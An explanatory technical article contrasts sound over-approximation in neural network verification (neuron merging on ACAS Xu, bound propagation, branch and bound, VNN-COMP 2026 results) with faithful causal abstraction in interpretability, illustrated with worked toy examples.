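# Sound over-approximation and faithful causal abstraction as ways to simplify neural networks

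## Two standards for a simplified network: sound and faithful

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small arithmetic steps. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets its numerical settings, called weights. Every step can be inspected, but there are a great many, and listing them explains very little. Two lines of research address this by replacing the network with something simpler. Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and hardware, builds a simpler object whose outputs bound the network's outputs, so that a proof about the simpler object also applies to the network. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, looks for a short algorithm whose steps correspond to steps in the network, and tests the correspondence by changing the network's internal values and recording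 the effect.

Researchers in verification and interpretability both call a simplified network an abstraction, but verification researchers want it to be sound, while interpretability researchers want it to be faithful. An abstraction can meet either requirement while failing the other badly.

### Networks, specifications and queries

The basic case is a feedforward network, in which values pass from an input layer through one or more hidden layers to an output layer, without looping back. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the preceding layer and may add a constant. A hidden neuron then applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. Most of the verification literature uses the rectified linear unit, or ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. The network's activations are the values that its neurons take on a particular input.

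Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, use a network small enough to run by hand. One input feeds two hidden neurons with weights 1 and −1, and the output is the first neuron's value plus twice the second's. When the input is 3, the hidden activations are 3 and 0, so the output is 3. When the input is −3, they are 0 and 3, so the output is 6.

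A specification states precisely which inputs are allowed and what the network must output on them. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example: if a network classifies a photograph as a car, it must also classify as a car every copy rotated by up to a given number of degrees. Verification tools usually receive the specification in negated form, as a query made up of a network N, an input condition P and a forbidden output condition Q. The tool then checks whether any input x satisfies P while N(x) satisfies Q. Such an input is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds. For the two-neuron network above, let P be "x lies between −1 and 1" and let Q be "the output exceeds 2". The output equals x for positive inputs and −2x for negative ones, so it never exceeds 2 in this range, and the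 property holds.

Larger networks can't be checked by inspection like that. Running the network on sample inputs can't settle the question either because, as Singh and colleagues point out, the allowed set may be infinite and the untested inputs may include some that turn up in deployment. Elboher and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete even for simple networks and specifications, so every known exact method can take time exponential in the size of the network. This makes a smaller substitute network appealing.

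### Soundness, completeness and over-approximation

An over-approximation of a network N is a simpler object whose possible outputs include, or bound from one side, every output of N on the stated inputs. Elboher and colleagues merge neurons to build a smaller network N̄ such that N(x) ≤ N̄(x) for every input x. If a verifier then shows that N̄(x) ≤ c for every allowed input, N(x) ≤ c must also hold for those inputs. Many other verifiers leave the network unchanged and use bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, ranges that are certain to contain every activation.

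A method is sound if it never declares a property proved when the network violates it. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query as true or false. Over-approximation makes soundness easy to achieve but usually sacrifices completeness, because N̄ may exceed c at an input where N does not. Such an input is called a spurious counterexample, since it violates the property on the simplified network but not on the original. The verifier can then make the abstraction more detailed and try again, which is called refinement, or it can return "unknown". *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) allows a solver to answer "holds", "violated" or "unknown".

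The idea is much older than its use on networks. In *Abstract interpretation*, Cousot and Cousot (1977) set out a general theory for analysing computer programs by approximation. For instance, an analyser can track an interval containing all the values of a variable instead of the values themselves. In *Abstract Interpretation*, an online introduction to the theory, Cousot calls an abstraction sound when no conclusion drawn from it is wrong about the program.

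The terminology varies slightly between papers. *FAME* (2026), which presents a method for explaining network decisions with formal guarantees, describes soundness as the absence of false positives, where a positive is a certificate. Cousot associates unsoundness with false negatives, where a positive is an alarm. If a solver reports a violation that does not exist, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* treats this as a failure of completeness, while *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) treats it as a failure of soundness. All four sources agree that the answer "holds" must never be wrong, which is the requirement that matters most for safety.

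That guarantee holds for the network as a mathematical function and for the verifier as designed. Software bugs can break it by making a correctly designed verifier return a false proof, and *SoundnessBench* (2024) points out that such an error is hard to notice when nobody can find a counterexample to the claim. Rounding can also break the guarantee. A proof about the full-precision model might not hold for the deployed one, which may do its arithmetic differently, and *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) uses this difference to construct networks that mislead every sound verifier its authors know of.

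### Faithfulness and causal abstraction

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the network computes its output, not only what it outputs. The distinction matters because different procedures can compute the same function. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on a logic task with this feature. The formulas "(a and b) or c" and "(a or c) and (b or c)" agree on all eight combinations of true and false, so we cannot tell from inputs and outputs alone which one the model implements.

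An intervention can distinguish two programs that give the same output for every input. Intervening on a computation means setting one of its internal variables to a chosen value and letting everything downstream run as usual. Suppose one program computes "(a and b) or c", another computes the equivalent "(a or c) and (b or c)", and a, b and c are all false. Forcing "a and b" to true in the first program makes its output true. Forcing "a or c" to true in the second leaves its output false, because "b or c" is still false.

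Causal abstraction turns this into a standard by requiring that interventions on a high-level algorithm have the same effects as the matching interventions on a network. Interventions are matched using an alignment map, a function that specifies which part of the network's activations stands for which variable of the algorithm. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers already know, in a sense, all the low-level causal facts about a network, including every weight, but lack a way to tell whether a readable algorithm is a faithful interpretation of those facts or a just-so story. Geiger and colleagues propose causal abstraction as the common language for deciding this.

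The theory began outside machine learning, with the question of when a coarse causal model may stand in for a detailed one. Zhang's short survey *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024) recounts the case that motivated early work. Experiments seemed to show both that raising total cholesterol increases the risk of heart disease and that it lowers the risk. Total cholesterol combines two kinds, LDL and HDL, which affect the heart differently, so setting the total to a given value is not a single intervention. As *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) explains, two treatments can produce the same total with different mixtures of LDL and HDL. A model that contains only the total cannot predict the effects of both treatments correctly. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein et al., 2017) gave a condition that excludes such cases. Roughly, intervening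 on the detailed model and then summarising the outcome must give the same result as intervening directly on the summary.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, thought this condition too permissive. It let the modeller choose how interventions translate between levels separately from how states translate, and a convenient choice could hide real differences. In their stricter notion of abstraction, the map between states determines the map between interventions. One of their examples also shows that whether a coarse model is adequate depends on which interventions it must cover. Ninety-nine voters respond to two advertisements, and a coarse model replaces their votes with the totals of three groups. This works well if the only interventions are to air or withhold an advertisement, but the coarse model has no obvious counterpart for an intervention that changes voter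 3's vote.

Neural networks suit this kind of test unusually well. As Geiger and colleagues remark, an experimenter can measure and control every activation in a network exactly, but can reach only a few variables in a brain or an economy, and those imprecisely. The standard experiment is the interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the network on a source input, copies the activations that stand for some variable of the algorithm, and pastes them into a run on a different input, called the base input. The experimenter then makes the same swap in the algorithm and compares the two outputs. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of tested interventions for which these outputs match.

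### Two toy cases

Let f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2, where x1 and x2 are both between 0 and 1. A single ReLU neuron computes f exactly on this square, since the sum is never negative. The function g(x1, x2) = 2(x1 + x2) is a sound over-approximation of f because it is at least as large as f at every allowed input. The maximum of g is 4, which proves that f ≤ 5. But g cannot prove that f ≤ 3, even though f never exceeds 2. The point (1, 1) is a spurious counterexample, because g is 4 there while f is only 2. Refining g to 1.4(x1 + x2), which has a maximum of 2.8, would prove that f ≤ 3.

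However, g is a poor description of f, because it gives double the right value at every input except (0, 0). A sound upper bound can be too high by any amount, so the proof that f ≤ 5 did not need g to resemble f even this much. The constant 5, which depends on neither input, is also never below f and proves the same thing.

Now take a network with two hidden neurons,

M(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + 10·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.9),

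and the algorithm "compute S = x1 + x2, output S", with S aligned to both hidden neurons together. The neuron with the threshold stays at zero unless the sum of the inputs exceeds 1.9. That happens only in a triangle at the corner (1, 1), with two sides of length 0.1 and so an area of 0.005. An interchange intervention overwrites both hidden neurons with their values on the source, so the output is simply M of the source, and the base input makes no difference. The algorithm, after the same swap, outputs the source's sum. The two therefore agree under every interchange intervention whose source lies outside the triangle, and disagree under every one whose source lies inside it.

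If the sources are uniformly random, the true interchange-intervention accuracy is 0.995. A researcher who draws a hundred sources will miss the triangle with probability 0.995¹⁰⁰, about 0.61, and will then report a perfect score. But M(1, 1) = 2 + 10 × 0.1 = 3, while the algorithm outputs 2, so it would be wrong to conclude from the algorithm that the network never exceeds 2.

Bound propagation is easy to apply to this network. The sum of the inputs lies between 0 and 2, so the plain neuron's output lies between 0 and 2, and the output of the neuron with the threshold lies between 0 and 0.1. M therefore lies between 0 and 3. These bounds hold at the corner too, without anyone having to search for it.

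Testing 598 random sources would reduce the chance of missing the triangle to below 5 per cent. But if the last term of M were 100·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.99), the triangle would shrink to an area of 0.00005, while the error at (1, 1) would be as large as before. The chance of missing the triangle with 598 random sources would then be about 97 per cent.

A different kind of intervention would find the problem much faster. Setting the thresholded neuron to 0.1, on an input where it is normally zero, raises the output of the original M by 1. The algorithm has no counterpart for this intervention because S stands for both neurons at once, which is the same problem as with voter number 3. If S were aligned to the plain neuron alone, the thresholded neuron would count as irrelevant, and the same intervention would refute that claim. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*,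 Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) found evidence that such checks matter. They tested more than thirty measures of explanation quality on ten systems with known correct explanations and deliberately broken alternatives. Only the causal measures reliably distinguished the correct explanations from the broken ones, and only when they included interventions on the components that an explanation leaves out.

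### All inputs, or the interventions someone tested

An exact causal abstraction that held for every input would avoid the failure of the algorithm for M. An interchange intervention whose source and base are the same input is an ordinary run of the network, so agreement under all interchange interventions includes agreement on all outputs. Any bound on the algorithm's output would therefore hold for the network too. Geiger and colleagues classify abstract interpretation as a special case of causal abstraction, although their definition requires the two levels to match exactly, while soundness requires only that one enclose the other. The theory also has worst-case measures, including one described by Méloux and colleagues that takes the largest error over all interventions. The weakness is mostly in how researchers check the relation, because they sample interventions and average the results.

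Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, explains that an intervention score estimates an average over one distribution of inputs and one distribution of interventions, so changing either distribution changes the claim. One experiment compared a classifier of handwritten digits with a simplified version that kept 256 of the 512 neurons in a hidden layer. When each retained neuron was swapped with probability 0.1, the two gave the same answer in an estimated 99.0 per cent of cases. Raising the probability to 0.5 lowered the estimate to 68.9 per cent. Asiaee supplies confidence intervals that stay valid even if the evaluator stops early or searches for failures. However, these intervals are only for the average, and M has an average of 0.995.

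Failures can also cluster in trained networks, as they do in M. In the logic task of Li and colleagues, one candidate alignment for the model's final answer had an interchange-intervention accuracy of about 0.78. It worked mostly on inputs where "a and b" is false, so that the answer reduces to c, and failed where "a and b" is true. The overall score does not reveal this pattern, so it would not have helped a user whose inputs all made "a and b" true.

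A sound verifier proves statements of the form "for every input x in this set, N(x) ≤ c", where the set may be infinite. Interchange-intervention accuracy measures how often the network and the algorithm gave the same output for the tested pairs of inputs and internal variables. Cousot classes debugging as unsound because it leaves some executions out, and a finite set of interchange interventions is unsound by the same criterion. The interventions do give information about internal variables, whereas a bound such as f ≤ 5 gives none.

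## Merging neurons to verify a collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses readings of a nearby aircraft's position, speed and direction to select one of 45 small neural networks. That network scores five instructions: turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or "clear of conflict", meaning the aircraft can keep its course. The system chooses the instruction with the lowest score. Each network has 5 inputs, 5 outputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. That is tiny by today's standards, but when Elboher and colleagues gave 90 queries about these networks to Marabou, a sound and complete verifier, it settled only 35 within the 20-hour limit for each query.

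Elboher and colleagues therefore give the verifier their merged network instead, whose output is never lower than the original's. The method needs a single output and a forbidden condition of the form "the output exceeds c", but a small change to the network can put many other queries in this form. For instance, "y2 > y1 or y2 > y3" is true exactly when ReLU(y2 − y1) + ReLU(y2 − y3) is greater than 0, so three extra neurons are enough to express it.

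### Sorting neurons by their effect on the output

Raising a neuron's value can raise some neurons in the next layer and lower others, so its effect on the output may depend on the input. To remove this ambiguity before merging any neurons, the method first replaces each hidden neuron with two copies that have the same incoming weights. One copy keeps the positive outgoing weights and the other keeps the negative ones.

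A second pass works backwards from the output. A neuron is increasing if raising its value never lowers the output, and decreasing if lowering its value never lowers the output. The output neuron is increasing. In each earlier layer, the method splits every neuron again, into one copy that feeds only increasing neurons and one that feeds only decreasing neurons. A copy is increasing if it has positive weights to increasing neurons or negative weights to decreasing neurons, and decreasing otherwise. Negative weights to decreasing neurons make a copy increasing because raising the copy lowers those neurons, which never lowers the output.

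All the copies of a neuron have the same value, and together they carry all its outgoing weights, so the rewritten network computes exactly the same function as the original. However, it can have up to four times as many hidden neurons, or 1,200 for an ACAS Xu network.

### Why merging never lowers the output

Two neurons in the same layer can merge if they belong to the same class of these four. If they are increasing, the merged neuron takes the larger of their two incoming weights from each neuron in the preceding layer. If they are decreasing, it takes the smaller. In both cases, its outgoing weights are the sums of theirs. Merging as many neurons as possible leaves at most four in each hidden layer.

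To see why the output cannot fall, let a_p and b_p be the incoming weights of two increasing neurons, and let u_p ≥ 0 be the values that arrive from the preceding layer. Then

Σ max(a_p, b_p)·u_p ≥ Σ a_p·u_p,

and the same holds with b_p on the right. ReLU preserves this order, so the merged neuron's value t is at least as large as the values v and v′ of the two original neurons. If their outgoing weights to some neuron in the next layer are w and w′, their joint contribution changes from wv + w′v′ to (w + w′)t. This is the same as raising both original neurons to t, and raising an increasing neuron never lowers the output. For decreasing neurons the minimum makes t no larger than v or v′, which has the same effect on the output.

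The inequality depends on u_p being non-negative, because multiplying by a negative number makes the larger weight give the smaller product. From the second hidden layer onwards, the incoming values are ReLU outputs, so they are non-negative. But the first hidden layer receives the network's inputs, which may be negative. Elboher and colleagues state the result for every input and omit the proof, although they rely on non-negative values when explaining their worked example.

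Merging can fail to over-approximate a network when inputs are negative, as their two-neuron network from the previous section shows. Its hidden neurons have incoming weights 1 and −1 and outgoing weights 1 and 2, so both are increasing. Merging them gives 3·ReLU(x), which is 0 at x = −3, while the original network outputs 6. This problem matters for ACAS Xu because its normalised inputs can be negative. An implementation can avoid it by leaving the first hidden layer unmerged. Alternatively, it can shift every input by its lower bound so that none is negative, adjust the neurons' constants to match, and take the larger constant when it merges two increasing neurons.

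The worked example has three increasing neurons, which receive two non-negative values x1 and x2 with incoming weights (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3). The outgoing weights of the first two neurons add up to 8, and the third has an outgoing weight of 4. Merging the first two gives incoming weights max(1, 4) = 4 and max(−2, −1) = −1, so their contribution becomes 8·ReLU(4x1 − x2). Adding the third neuron changes neither maximum and raises the outgoing weight to 12, so the merged neuron contributes 12·ReLU(4x1 − x2).

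The merged neuron contributes 48 at the point (1, 0). The three original neurons have the values 1, 4 and 2 there. Even if the second neuron had all of the first two neurons' outgoing weight, the three would contribute only 8 × 4 + 4 × 2 = 40.

### Refining after a spurious counterexample

Suppose the property is that the output never exceeds 40. The verifier may return (1, 0) as a counterexample for the merged network, but running the original network on (1, 0) shows that the counterexample is spurious. The next step is to split one of the original neurons off from the group. Elboher and colleagues choose this neuron by scoring each one. The score is the largest difference between one of the neuron's incoming weights and the corresponding merged weight, multiplied by the difference between the neuron's value and the merged value at the counterexample.

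The merged neuron has the value 4 at (1, 0). The first neuron's value is 1 and its weights differ from the merged ones by 3 and 1, so it scores 3 × 3 = 9. The third neuron's value is 2 and both its weights differ by 2, so it scores 2 × 2 = 4. The second neuron has the same value as the merged one and scores 0. The first neuron has the highest score, so it leaves the group, and the other two stay merged.

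This score is only a rule of thumb, since it leaves out the outgoing weights. Splitting off the first neuron lowers the output at (1, 0) by three times its outgoing weight, while splitting off the third lowers it by 2 × 4 = 8. If the first neuron's outgoing weight were 2, the third would have been the better choice. A poor choice makes verification slower but cannot produce a false proof, because the network remains an over-approximation after every split.

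The full procedure uses counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which researchers had long used to verify hardware and software. It merges neurons, runs the verifier on the smaller network, and stops if the verifier proves the property or finds a counterexample that also violates the property in the original network. Otherwise it splits a group of merged neurons and runs the verifier again.

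This loop always ends if the verifier does. All the merging happens before the loop begins, and each refinement splits one group of neurons into two. An ACAS Xu network has at most 1,200 neurons to separate, so the loop makes fewer than 1,200 refinements. If no earlier round settles the query, every group eventually contains a single neuron. The network then computes the same function as the original, so no counterexample to it can be spurious, and the verifier's next answer is final. In this worst case, verifying the original directly would have been better, because the verifier must first check all the coarser networks, and the last network still contains the extra copies of neurons.

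### How much smaller the ACAS Xu networks became

Elboher and colleagues first compared two starting points for the loop. One was the network merged as far as possible. In the other, merging stopped once the network violated the property on one of a set of sample inputs. They expected the second to work better because it begins closer to the original, but the first was almost always faster. In the runs that started from the fully merged network and finished, the final network averaged 268.8 nodes, including inputs and outputs, which is only 13 per cent fewer than the 310 in the original.

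The comparison with plain Marabou used the 90 queries mentioned above, which covered two properties on each of the 45 networks. Marabou solved 58 of them with merging and 35 without. On the queries that both versions solved, merging cut the median time from 63,671 seconds (almost 18 hours) to 1,045 seconds (about 17 minutes). The final networks in this experiment averaged 385 nodes, more than the original 310, so the speed-up did not come from having fewer neurons. Elboher and colleagues presume that these networks were easier to verify because many of the original neurons were still merged.

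A third experiment, on 900 robustness queries, did produce much smaller networks. Each query was about whether a small change to an input could make the second-best instruction overtake the best. The final networks had an average of 104.4 nodes, and merging cut the median time on queries that both versions solved from 15.07 seconds to 0.026. However, Marabou solved 893 queries without merging and only 805 with it. The researchers had also chosen inputs at which the best instruction was well ahead, which makes robustness easier to prove with a coarse over-approximation.

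Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, later tested the method on ACAS Xu robustness queries and found no reduction. The final networks averaged between 684 and 887 hidden neurons, depending on the settings, against 300 in the original. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier figure of 104.4. Liu and colleagues used smaller perturbations and a one-hour time limit, which should, if anything, have made the final networks smaller. They attribute the poor result largely to the initial quadrupling.

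### Freezing neurons, raising thresholds and reusing work

Liu and colleagues' tool, NARv, only doubles the network at the start. A connection pushes the output up if it has a positive weight and leads to an increasing neuron, or a negative weight and leads to a decreasing one. One copy of each neuron keeps these connections and the other keeps the rest. Two classes are enough because the choice between maximum and minimum depends only on whether a neuron is increasing or decreasing.

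NARv can also freeze a neuron, replacing it with a constant. The constant is an upper bound on the neuron's value if the neuron is increasing and a lower bound if it is decreasing. NARv finds these bounds by bound propagation, then adds the constant's contribution to the next layer. Freezing can be much more accurate than merging two neurons with very different weights. In one small example, the original network outputs 5. Merging two of its neurons raises the output to 15, while freezing one of them raises it only to 7.

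Liu and colleagues also found that the order of mergers matters when they affect neighbouring layers. Suppose two increasing neurons feed two increasing neurons in the next layer, the first with weights 1 and 0 and the second with weights 0 and 1. Merging the earlier pair first adds the weights, giving 1 and 1, and merging the later pair then takes the maximum, 1. In the opposite order, the maxima are 1 and 1, and their sum is 2. Both results are sound, but undoing the mergers in an arbitrary order can produce a network that no longer bounds the original. NARv therefore records which steps it must undo before others.

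On the ACAS Xu queries, NARv's final networks averaged between 210 and 271 hidden neurons, a reduction of 10 to 30 per cent. At the largest perturbation, NARv verified 886 of 900 queries, while the method of Elboher and colleagues verified 327 with its better settings. On a larger network with 512 hidden neurons, which classifies handwritten digits, NARv verified 20 of 25 queries at the largest perturbation, while Marabou alone verified 7. At the smallest perturbation, both verified all 25, but NARv took 100 seconds on average and Marabou took 60.

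In *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022) also raised the threshold c to try to avoid spurious counterexamples. In their example, the original network computes 34x for inputs between 20 and 21, so its output lies between 680 and 714. Merging its two hidden neurons gives 70x, which lies between 1,400 and 1,470, so the merged network can't be used to prove that the original never exceeds 800. But the merged output is always at least 1,400 − 714 = 686 higher than the original. It is therefore enough to prove that the merged output never exceeds 800 + 686 = 1,486, which holds because its maximum is 1,470.

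But the bound of 714 already proves the property without a merged network. In general, the raised threshold rules out a counterexample only when the bound on the original network has already proved the property. Let u be the upper bound on the original output and l the lower bound on the merged output, so that the raised threshold is c + l − u. The merged output is at least l everywhere, so it can stay within this threshold at some input only if u ≤ c, and then the original output never exceeds c.

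The experiments nevertheless showed a large improvement. The tool finished 2,674 queries with the raised thresholds, including 851 on ACAS Xu, and 1,618 without them, including 397 on ACAS Xu. The improvement seems to come from the bounds themselves. When Cohen and colleagues computed the bounds with the crudest of three methods, the tool finished 397 ACAS Xu queries, the same number as without raised thresholds.

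The verifier also wastes effort by starting from scratch after each refinement. Marabou searches by cases, assuming that a given ReLU is active (its input is positive) or inactive (its output is zero). *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) reuses some results from before the refinement. Suppose the verifier has found no violation in the case where a merged increasing neuron is active. After that neuron is split in two, the verifier can skip the case where both parts are active, as long as its other assumptions match. Any violation there would also have made the merged neuron active and violated the property on the coarser network. This reduced timeouts on 1,080 ACAS Xu queries from 125 to 102. However, the method requires changes inside the verifier, and the extra bookkeeping took nearly 10 per cent of the running time.

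### Merging neurons that behave alike on data

All these methods choose the merged weights so that the output moves in a known direction. *DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) instead merges neurons that behave alike. It runs a set of inputs through the network, records each neuron's activations, and uses a standard clustering algorithm to group neurons with similar activations. It keeps one neuron from each group, leaves that neuron's incoming weights unchanged, and adds the other neurons' outgoing weights to its own.

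The resulting network tends to resemble the original, but its output may be higher or lower, so a proof about it does not automatically apply to the original. Ashok and colleagues therefore bound the error in each layer. It is at most the error passed on from the preceding layer plus the distance between each removed neuron and its replacement. They use these distances to widen the output ranges that a verifier computes for the smaller network.

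This correction sharply limits how many neurons can be removed. Their test network, another digit classifier, had six hidden layers of 300 neurons, and a verifier based on bound propagation could prove it robust on 197 of 200 images in 48 minutes. With 14.7 per cent of the neurons removed, 195 proofs carried over to the original, and the whole process took 36 minutes. With 19.4 per cent removed, the verifier still proved the smaller network robust on 196 images, but none of those proofs carried over. When they aimed only to preserve accuracy, Ashok and colleagues could remove 39.9 per cent of the neurons from a network of this shape and lose 0.2 per cent accuracy. They did not try ACAS Xu, whose networks they considered too compact to contain much redundancy and whose training data are hard to obtain.

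Even the proofs that carried over assume that distances measured on the data hold for every input near a data point. For example, if a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−3x) and the only data point is 0, both neurons output 0 there, so the measured distance between them is 0. Merging them by keeping the first neuron gives 2·ReLU(x), which never exceeds 2 for x between −1 and 1, but the original network outputs 3 at x = −1. Such a failure is less likely with a real dataset, which has many more points, because the measured distance adds up the differences over all of them, but it is still possible.

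Chau, Křetínský and Mohr (2023) found the same trade-off in *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks*. Merging neurons by their weights allows guarantees for any input, while merging them by their activations follows the original network much more closely on typical inputs but makes the error harder to bound. Chau and colleagues also object that the method of Elboher and colleagues builds the property into the network, so nobody can reuse the smaller network for a different property.

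### Proofs that another program can check

*Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) also merges neurons with similar values, but it computes the range of each neuron over the whole set of allowed inputs. It removes the neurons in a group and adds an interval to the next layer that is certain to contain their contribution. For example, a neuron with a value between 0.09 and 0.11 and an outgoing weight of −5 becomes the interval from −0.55 to −0.45. This works for any activation function that acts on each neuron separately, not only ReLU. The smaller network is sound only for the inputs used to compute the ranges, so a new set of inputs usually requires a new reduced network. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses the same construction to compute explanations with formal guarantees.

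To guard against software bugs, some verifiers, including a version of Marabou, produce a proof that a separate program can check. But a proof about a merged network does not show that the merging was correct. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose a two-part proof in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*. Marabou supplies the first part, which shows that the smaller network satisfies the property. The second part shows, layer by layer, that each of Ladner and Althoff's intervals contains the contribution of the neurons it replaces. The checker does not need to choose which neurons to merge, so it can be much simpler than the tool that does.

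They expect such proofs to be shorter than proofs about the full network, because the size of a Marabou proof can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. But they describe the paper as work in progress and leave implementation and measurements for later. Their rules also do not cover the original method, which takes maxima and minima. A checker for that method would have to confirm that the values entering each merged layer are non-negative, including the inputs to the first hidden layer.

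## Bounding outputs layer by layer: the verifiers and their 2026 competition

Most current verifiers keep the whole network and use bound propagation instead of merging neurons. If the resulting ranges are too wide to settle a query, the verifier splits the problem into cases and computes tighter ranges for each.

### Intervals and the dependencies they lose

The simplest form of bound propagation is interval arithmetic. The verifier starts with a range for every value that enters a layer. To find the lowest possible weighted sum, it multiplies each positive weight by the lower end of the matching range and each negative weight by the upper end, then adds the products and the constant. Swapping the ends gives the highest possible sum. ReLU turns a range [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)], and the verifier repeats the process for the next layer. This takes little computation, and the final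 range is guaranteed to contain every output.

Intervals give the range of each neuron but lose the dependencies between neurons. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and two neurons both compute ReLU(x). Their difference is always 0. But each neuron has the range [0, 1], so interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1] for the difference, as if one neuron could be 0 while the other was 1.

The same thing happens without any ReLU. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) takes two inputs between −1 and 1 and computes their sum and difference. Adding these gives twice the first input, which lies between −2 and 2, but interval bounds give −4 to 4. The excess width can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

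### Carrying lines back to the input

Two methods from 2018 and 2019, CROWN and DeepPoly, keep track of these dependencies by bounding each neuron with straight lines instead of constants. Let z be the weighted sum that enters a ReLU, with bounds l and u. If l ≥ 0, the neuron simply outputs z, and if u ≤ 0, it outputs 0. In both cases a single line describes it exactly. The neuron is undecided if l < 0 < u, and then the verifier encloses it between two lines:

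λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1.

The upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u), the two ends of the ReLU's graph over this range. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope λ from 0 to 1 keeps it below the graph.

To find an upper bound on the output, the verifier starts with the output written as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons. It replaces each neuron with its upper line if the weight is positive and its lower line if the weight is negative. The result is a linear expression in the sums that enter those neurons, and each sum is a linear expression in the previous layer's neurons. The verifier repeats the substitution until only the network's inputs remain. Terms that depend on the same input can then cancel, which they never do in interval arithmetic. The bound is the maximum of the final expression over the allowed inputs. The verifier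 needs l and u for every hidden neuron to draw the lines, so it first runs the same procedure for the earlier layers.

For x between −1 and 1, the output of the two-neuron network from the first section, ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x), never exceeds 2. Intervals give an upper bound of only 3, because each neuron has the range [0, 1]. The upper lines are enough to prove the bound of 2. Both neurons are undecided, with l = −1 and u = 1, so their upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. The output is therefore at most (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x) = 1.5 − x/2, which reaches its maximum of 2 at x = −1.

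Linear bounds can be loose even with the best slopes. In the example of the two identical neurons, both are undecided if x lies between −1 and 1, and the upper bound on their difference is (x + 1)/2 − λx. Its maximum is 1 if λ is 0 or 1, and falls to 1/2 at the best slope, λ = 1/2, although the true difference is 0. α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. Every slope between 0 and 1 is valid, so a poor search can make the bound loose but not false.

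### Branch and bound as refinement

A verifier can close this gap by splitting an undecided neuron into its two cases. If the first neuron is active, its output is x, and a lower line of slope 1 for the second neuron gives an upper bound of x − x = 0. If the first neuron is inactive, its output is 0, and a lower line of slope 0 gives 0 − 0 = 0. The bound is exact in both cases, which together cover every input.

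This is branch and bound. The verifier computes bounds for the whole problem, splits a neuron if they are inconclusive, and repeats the process in every case that remains open. The loop resembles the refinement of merged networks, but each step divides the inputs into cases instead of separating merged neurons. Once every ReLU has a fixed state, the network is linear on the remaining inputs, so linear programming can settle the case exactly. The method is therefore complete in principle, but n undecided neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases, and an ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons.

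α,β-CROWN speeds this up by processing the cases in large batches on a graphics processor (GPU). Each split adds a constraint such as z ≥ 0. The β part includes this constraint in the bound with an adjustable multiplier, which avoids solving a separate linear program for every case. For networks with few inputs, some tools split the input ranges instead of the neurons.

### What the verifiers solved in 2026

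In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compared 13 tools on rented machines of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 queries about 467 networks, including aircraft and robot controllers, image classifiers, malware detectors and models of power grids. Each benchmark's proposer set its time limits. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer, lost 150 for a wrong one, and scored nothing for a timeout or "unknown".

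α,β-CROWN won, settling 3,164 queries, or 94 per cent. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 and had no wrong answers in the main track. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. PyRAT came third with 2,679. A deliberately simple baseline, which searches for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation without any branching, settled 1,551.

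The results of α,β-CROWN on six of the benchmarks show the range of sizes:

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per query | Proved | Refuted | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 200 |
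| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 18 |

Three tools settled every ACAS Xu query within a limit of two minutes per query. In 2019, Marabou settled only 35 of the 90 queries that Elboher and colleagues gave it, with a limit of 20 hours per query. The queries differ and the hardware has improved, but both sets use the same 45 networks.

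Small networks count heavily in the overall figure of 94 per cent, since almost a third of the queries concerned the sentence classifiers. These classifiers take as input 30 numbers that a separate language model computes from each sentence, and the verifier checks a box of such numbers. α,β-CROWN left 209 queries unresolved, 190 of them on five image-classification benchmarks.

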